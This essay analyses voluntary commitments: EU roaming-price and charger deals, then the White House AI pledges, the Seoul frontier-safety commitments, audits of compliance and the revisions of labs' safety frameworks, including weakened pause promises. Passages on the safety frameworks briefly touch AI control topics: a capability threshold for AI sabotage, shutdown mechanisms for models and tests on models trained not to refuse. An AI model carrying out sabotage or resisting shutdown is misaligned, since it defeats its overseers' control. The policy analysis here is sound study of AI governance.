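The 2007 law did not cover texts or data. In February 2008 Viviane Reding, the telecoms commissioner, told the industry's annual congress in Barcelona that she would regulate these prices too unless operators cut them by 1 July. "I have no appetite at all for regulating again," she said, according to The Register's *Reding sets 1 July deadline for data roaming charge cuts* (2008). European Commission slides give 12 cents a text as the benchmark.

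This threat was very credible because the same commissioner had just obtained a similar law. Monitoring was also good. Regulators collected prices every six months from 150 providers that served around 95 per cent of EU roaming customers. In June Reding wrote to the head of every mobile operator in the EU to ask what they charged, and 82 replied.

The table shows average prices before and after the 2007 law, which applied only to calls. The figures come from the European Commission's 2008 assessment, and the 2009 caps come from the telecoms.com column *The Common Good*.

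| Service | April to June 2007 | January to March 2008 | Legal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a call, retail, per minute | €0.77 | €0.49 or less | €0.49 from 2007 |
| Making a call, wholesale, per minute | €0.46 | €0.25 | €0.30 from 2007 |
| Sending a text, retail | €0.29 | €0.285 | €0.11 from 2009 |
| Data, retail, per megabyte | €5.81 | €3.65 | none in 2009 |
| Data, wholesale, per megabyte | €3.22 | €2.00 | €1.00 from 2009 |

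(The retail figure for calls in 2008 is for the regulated tariff, which most customers had.)

Text prices hardly moved. The GSM Association, which represents operators, claimed a fall of 18 per cent up to April 2008, but the regulators' figures show less than 2 per cent. By the deadline, the Commission still described prices as unchanged in its slides. In July it concluded that prices remained too high, and in September it proposed a second law, which took effect a year after the deadline.

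The arithmetic helps to explain why operators waited. Roaming customers sent about 2.5 billion texts in 2007, so cutting the price from 28.5 to 12 cents would have cost the industry roughly €410 million a year if people sent no more texts than before. The law later capped the price at 11 cents. In the models of voluntary agreements, a firm accepts a deal because it costs less than the expected law, but Reding's benchmark would have cost operators almost as much per text as the law did. Operators that waited could also charge high prices for another year, and a single operator that cut its price would not have prevented the law.

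Data prices fell by more than a third over the same months and under the same threat. Regulators thought operators had commercial reasons to cut these prices regardless of political pressure, because demand was growing fast and travellers could use Wi-Fi or buy a local SIM card instead. Texts had no such competition, and few people choose a network for its price per text abroad.

In early February 2008, five operators, including 3 and KPN, also made agreements that cut the wholesale price of roaming data to 25 cents a megabyte, as The Register reported in *Operators race to pre-empt Euro data roaming cap* (2008). But a deal among a few networks has a limited effect when customers' phones also connect to others. In an example from the Commission, an operator that sends 80 per cent of its traffic to a partner at 25 cents a megabyte and the rest to a network that charges €10 still pays an average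 of €2.20.

### Shared standards and costly restraint

The Commission wanted different things from phone makers and network operators. Suppose that two phone makers each earn 10 with their own plugs and would each earn 12 if both used the same one. A maker that switches alone has to pay for new designs and earns 9, so neither wants to go first. Economists call this a coordination problem, and a push from outside can help solve it. Once both have switched, a maker that went back to its own plug would earn 10 instead of 12, so the agreement holds without much supervision.

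Suppose that two network operators each earn 10 from high roaming prices. An operator that cuts its prices earns 6, whatever its rival does, because the lower price attracts few new customers. A promise to cut prices therefore requires costly restraint. An operator will keep it only to avoid a law that would cost it more, and will want to raise its prices again if the threat of that law fades.

Verheugen said that a standard charger would cut manufacturers' costs, according to Deutsche Welle's *One size fits all*. The market after 2014 is better evidence that most makers gained from a standard. For four years no memorandum was in force, and makers could have used any connector they liked. The market did not go back to 30 chargers, and most makers moved from micro-USB to USB-C. The exception was Apple, which earned money from having a different plug. The promise solved a coordination problem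 for most of the industry but required costly restraint from Apple, one of its largest members, and the EU eventually needed a law to bring Apple in.

Differences in industry concentration could explain some of this. Ten companies accounted for about 90 per cent of the phone market, while roaming involved well over a hundred providers. But six large operators did agree on wholesale prices, and concentration can't explain why the operators that resisted cheaper texts were cutting data prices.

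AI developers make both kinds of promise. If they agree on a common format for reporting safety tests, each gains because it can read the others' results. A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue, and loses more if its rivals release theirs.

Meyer's case shows that a shared standard can still fail. He argues that every part of the transport industry would have gained from the new container in the long run, which should have made it a coordination problem, and he describes the gains as fairly evenly spread. But barge operators and shipping lines faced the cost of adapting straight away. Barge operators would have had to rebuild their barges, while a phone maker that disliked micro-USB could supply a cheap adaptor. The Commission had also let phone makers choose their own standard, but in freight it backed a design that one group of companies had drawn up for itself.

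The adaptor was the kind of flexible term that Héritier and Eckert say helps an industry settle disputes over cost. The freight companies had no such term, and nobody offered to pay for the barges.

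## The White House pledges of 2023 and the AI summit pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven AI developers made eight promises to the White House. The Biden administration said it would pursue legislation, but it published no draft. This threat was much vaguer than the one European mobile operators faced when the Commission told them to cut their prices for texts, because the operators already knew what a roaming law looked like.

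### Eight promises

The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities and weak points. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model). They would mark AI-generated audio and images and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would also research risks to society, such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

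The White House first limited the commitments to new models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. A company whose next model was weaker than the best of these could therefore argue that it had nothing to test or report. In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House then changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

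Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies had left some large questions open. The companies gave no rule for deciding when to release a model's weights for anyone to download, which Meta did with some of its most advanced models and most of the others avoided. They also didn't explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find a dangerous ability, report it as promised and release the model anyway.

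Congress posed little threat to AI developers. Ee and O'Brien mention a bipartisan Senate proposal to examine whether advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but such an inquiry would have placed little burden on them. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the pledges would lead to regulation or block it. The companies did say they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, so the pledges were, at least officially, a stopgap.

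In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which put some mandatory requirements on developers without a vote in Congress. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place. The chance that breaking these pledges would lead to a law (d in the keep-or-break rule) had probably never been large, and it then fell further.

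### The 2025 audit

Wang and colleagues were also the first to check comprehensively whether companies were keeping the commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording, and scored each company yes or no on every indicator. A yes required evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children" or "advance privacy".

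The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
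| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score is misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models received full credit for marking such content, which was worth 13 percentage points of their total. The eight companies that made these models averaged 83.9 per cent, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

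The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. Palantir's score accounts for the difference. Palantir receives all three points in the detailed scores, but the introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Without those three points, the average falls to 16.7 per cent. The overall average of 53.3 per cent includes them, so 22.9 per cent is the figure consistent with the rest of the results. Under either figure, most of the companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights.

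### Silence or breach

A zero in the audit means that the researchers found too little public evidence of compliance, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, and describing its defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

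A company's failure to disclose is stronger evidence of a broken pledge when the pledge was to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations of their leading model. This still does not prove that the other 11 companies broke their pledges, because some may not have released a model that the commitments covered.

The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step towards a commitment, even if the company also acted against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

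It is also unclear how much the pledges changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to advertise. *MIT Technology Review* also relied on companies' own accounts when it asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done. Six replied, and Wang and colleagues summarise the replies as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

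The audit's evidence ends just before Trump revoked the executive order, so it cannot show whether companies relaxed their efforts afterwards. Later evidence is hard to check. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities. It did not reveal which firms had done so or what types of incident the information covered, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

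### Why later signatories scored lower

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6. The first group had a head start of only two months, and both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so time explains little of the gap. (Apple had only about five months, which partly excuses its score.) Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

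Inflection signed with the first group but scored 36.7 per cent, below the second group's average. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74.4 per cent. Every forum member scored higher than every non-member, so membership predicts a company's score better than its signing date does.

The forum may also have helped. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it five days after the White House announcement, and it publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. Membership earned companies a point for sharing information about risks, but that added only 3.3 percentage points to their scores. It probably matters more that the forum's members were frontier developers or close to it. Several later signatories developed few or no models, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights made little sense for them.

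Some of the later companies may have signed mainly for the good publicity, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, but this can't be distinguished from a poor fit between the pledge and the companies using the scores alone. Adding them made the pledge look broader, but it still didn't include every frontier developer, since xAI never signed it.

### What companies promised at Seoul

xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. So did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The other nine of the 16 first signatories had already made the White House pledges, and all 16 now affirmed the same eight practices.

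The companies also took on the more demanding duty of each publishing a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept these commitments. The companies promised to be open about how they carried them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved. They would share more details with trusted parties, including their home governments, but the commitments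 gave those governments no power to judge or punish them.

Outside the EU, which was adopting a binding AI Act, the threat of legislation was again weak. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). In Britain, one of the two host countries, the Labour politician Peter Kyle promised during the 2024 election campaign to "require" leading developers to share their safety tests, and he later became the minister responsible. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI so as to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

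### Who published a framework

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). The table shows what the 20 signatories had done by late 2025. It is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| What the company had published | First 16 signatories | Added in February 2025 |
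|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower or more general | IBM, Samsung | – |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

(IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks. Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.)

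The deadline clearly had some effect. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris summit that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had just published frameworks and Google DeepMind had updated its own. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks, so any that missed the deadline were only weeks late. METR still counted 12 that December, so companies that had not published by early spring did not catch up during the rest of the year.

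Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. That was more than two years after they signed and 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed and had not published frameworks either.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, so q in the keep-or-break rule, the chance that someone notices a breach, was close to 1. Writing a framework took little staff time, and each company decided how strict its own would be. For a large American developer under constant press attention, the embarrassment of having no framework probably outweighed the effort of writing one. Mistral's failure to publish one was just as easy to see, but the commitments carried no penalty for it.

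### From publishing to acting

The Seoul signatories promised more than a published document. The December edition of METR's comparison records which of nine common elements each framework contained.

| Element | Frameworks that had it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | – |
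| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | – |

At Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough. Only six of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's set no conditions for halting either, and it had no capability thresholds. Lacking capability thresholds is not automatically a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. Every framework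 included a procedure for changing it, and several companies have since used theirs to loosen their conditions for stopping.

An element can also be present but weak. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks' contents and found that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would reach 51 per cent, almost three times the median, which was therefore a little over 17 per cent. Much of the shortfall can't be blamed on the difficulty of the task, because another company had already done better on each point.

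It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey. The institute recorded xAI as carrying out its framework, but the same report concludes that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its model release decisions.

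The institute wants much tighter rules, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company or its leaders endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. But its finding about xAI is specific enough that the company could rebut it by publishing such a procedure.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over the Seoul commitments is about Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat its rivals on common benchmarks, but published no safety report with it. In April, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than the state of the art. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, said the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was ready for full production. Only days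 earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short "model card", the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page version that included the results of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories later numbered 63 and included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", based mainly on its promise to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its models. The letter asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety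 reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

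Both sides had a case. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so, but not to publish by the day of release, so Google did not strictly miss a deadline. It did publish its test results, and eventually explained who had tested the model. But a safety report published a month after the model's public release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. The wide release also makes the "experimental" label hard to take seriously.

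Other companies also used the gaps in the wording. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report on it when the parliamentarians wrote to Google. The Seoul text was an incomplete contract of the kind Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe. It defined frontier AI only loosely and did not define deployment, so each developer could settle hard cases in its own favour.

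Journalists and campaigners did the monitoring here, with some success. Google did not answer a journalist's question about whether it had shared the model with governments until the letter was about to appear. But the campaigners had no way to punish Google. As legislators, the signatories could in principle have revived the threat of a law, but they wrote as individuals while their government was delaying its plans to regulate.

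### Later pledges, from the G7 to Dumfries House

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish regular reports on how they meet each commitment. The G7 had already started a similar scheme, the Hiroshima Process reporting scheme, in February 2025. Developers that join fill in a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The shared questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported and participation is voluntary. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted answers, but Meta, Mistral and xAI, which are also based in G7 countries, did not.

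The AI summit in India in February 2026 seems to have had less influence on these commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued there that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", according to the Future of Life Institute. That would postpone deciding who monitors developers until after they have built superintelligence. In November 2026, when governments and companies listed the earlier efforts they were building on, they included the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments but not the India summit.

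That list appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of nine countries signed the declaration on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI, the United States and China did not sign.

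Unlike the Seoul commitments, the declaration gives public authorities a supervisory role, at least in principle. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, overseen by those authorities and independently evaluated. Developers also commit to building ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation.

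How much this adds depends on what each country does next. The signatories set no deadline or penalty, and an authority can supervise developers only if national law gives it standards to apply and the power to inspect. The United States, home to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, is not a party. Several of the promises are also qualified. For example, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Still, a company that has agreed in writing to official oversight will find it harder to oppose a law that would create it.

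The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are looser. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI companies in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts international discussions, drafted them. LaCasse reports that developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that humans are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions and that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

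The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains, though critics could later quote them back at the companies. However, "honest by design" is even harder to check than a promise to publish a report. Google and Nvidia, which had both stayed out of the Paris Declaration, signed this text, possibly because it asks for less.

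None of these texts contains a sanction, but a court might impose one. Wildeford explains that when judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies normally do. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, one that skipped the tests and caused harm could find it harder to defend itself. The threat of a lawsuit would not require a new law or depend on who was in government. But the lawsuit would come only after someone had been harmed, and the threat would be strongest for the promises that most developers already keep.

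## AI developers' safety frameworks and their revisions

The safety frameworks that AI developers promised at the Seoul summit leave each company to judge for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause by the summer of 2026.

### From threshold to decision

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four of them:

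- helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- carrying out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself

The developer then tests the model. The leading companies use versions they have trained not to refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The results can still be hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

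A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic decides whether its safeguards are good enough through a Risk Report, which staff experts draft and the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the report and on any release or training plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its marginal risk is low, meaning that its model adds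 little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report in public, but they can't stop a release. The policy requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the published version leaves out important information.

The other frameworks are less clear about who decides. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. One of the institute's reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and xAI's doesn't define who decides.

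### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise remained through several revisions, and in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

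Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also sets itself safety goals in a public roadmap, but describes these as "not hard commitments".

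| Version | Date | Main change to the promise or to what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The promise stays, but full tests can be six months apart instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The promise stays, but the stronger security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
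| 3.0 | February 2026 | The duty to pause alone goes, and new duties depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can demand outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Steady AI progress no longer counts as crossing the AI research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help |

In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic added a sentence saying it is free to pause development, because some readers thought version 3.0 was unclear about this. Any company is already free to pause, so the sentence adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

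### When Anthropic still has to delay

Anthropic's competitor clauses are in an appendix to the policy. The two that can require a delay apply only to models past the AI research threshold. The last row of this table follows from what the other rows leave out and does not appear in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
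| Strong evidence that all rivals at this level have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close behind and the safeguards of at least one are weak or unknown | No duty to delay |

The last row probably describes the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

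It is also hard to say when a model has crossed the AI research threshold. The threshold is met if AI becomes able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

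METR's estimate is similar to Anthropic's threshold, but the two measures differ. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the growth of overall AI capabilities with the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's estimate therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It does suggest that the definition's wording, which Anthropic revised in April and July 2026, could soon matter a great deal.

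### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI's safeguards apply until a rival takes a specific action that outsiders can also observe, whereas Anthropic is required to delay only once it has evidence that the right conditions exist.

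Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) provided for pausing development or release if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Meta's first framework (February 2025) committed the company to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk it could not reduce. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had since effectively voided its commitment and that Meta had also retreated from its commitment.

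In METR's December 2025 comparison, all four companies' frameworks still set conditions for halting development, so "weakened" is a safer description than "dropped", at least up to that date.

These clauses also affect each other. If two developers each promise to stop if the other does, both can keep their word and carry on, because neither has promised to stop first. The institute found the same problem in statements from the first half of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a pause. The pause would happen only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together, and nobody had settled what would trigger it, what would end it or who would judge.

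### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The finding about weakened promises comes from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. Seven outside reviewers graded the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

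| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

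Anthropic has the best grade for its framework, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade also covers how well a framework identifies risks, defines thresholds and assigns responsibility, so a detailed framework can score well even if it leaves the company free to carry on.

The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. That may well have lowered all the grades, but it is less likely to have affected the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check against Anthropic's own text. The detailed evidence for the other three companies is thinner, consisting mainly of one reviewer's reading. The institute also relies largely on what companies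 choose to publish and can't verify their claims.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build in. The company added that it is also risky to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some merit. For example, one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do at Seoul. Open releases may even warrant stricter testing beforehand, since the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

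### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic bases its argument for dropping the duty to pause on the combined risk from all AI developers. If one developer stopped and the others carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In June 2026 the company added that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

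An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the developer goes ahead now, and 1 per cent if it pauses to make the model safer. A careless rival's model has a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that only the leading model is powerful enough to cause a disaster.

If the pause gives the rival a one-in-ten chance of taking the lead, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4 per cent, which is lower than the 2 per cent risk of going ahead. If the rival's chance is one in two, the risk of pausing rises to 3 per cent. The two choices are equally risky when the rival's chance is one in four. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against one of a few weeks.

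Anthropic's argument is also weaker if more than one model can be dangerous. Suppose the rival releases its model whether or not the careful developer pauses, and that model carries its own 5 per cent risk. Pausing then cuts the total risk from about 7 per cent to about 6, so it helps even if the rival continues. For Anthropic's argument to work here, its position at the frontier would have to make other companies' models safer.

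In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he believes in a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. He says that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

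Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that Anthropic's approach draws other companies into both races. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that copying Anthropic's standards is a bad trade if those standards are still far too low. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes gives up money or time for safety and sometimes doesn't.

Another objection is that a pause commitment matters most when a rival is close and investors want the next model, which is when Anthropic's reasoning lets a company carry on. A company with little to lose by stopping might stop without a commitment. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that a promise the company itself controls can become negotiable "precisely when it is most needed". Competition was also not new in 2026. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could have made its promise conditional from the start.

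The AI Monitor accepts that Anthropic may be partly right. Fixed stopping points may be too brittle for models whose abilities develop unevenly, and outside regulators may not yet have the skill to decide when a company should stop. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That may be the better arrangement, but it doesn't settle what a company should do before governments act.

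### Evidence or pressure

Developers learn from testing their models, so a framework that never changed would soon be out of date. A revision is more likely to be based on evidence than made under pressure if the company's stated reason would still make sense without competitors, and if the company made the change before it had a model that the old rule would have restricted.

In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time allowed between full tests from three months to six. It explained that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, which would be a good reason even without competitors. But Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed that it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days. Although the breach was trivial, the company had loosened a rule that it was struggling to follow.

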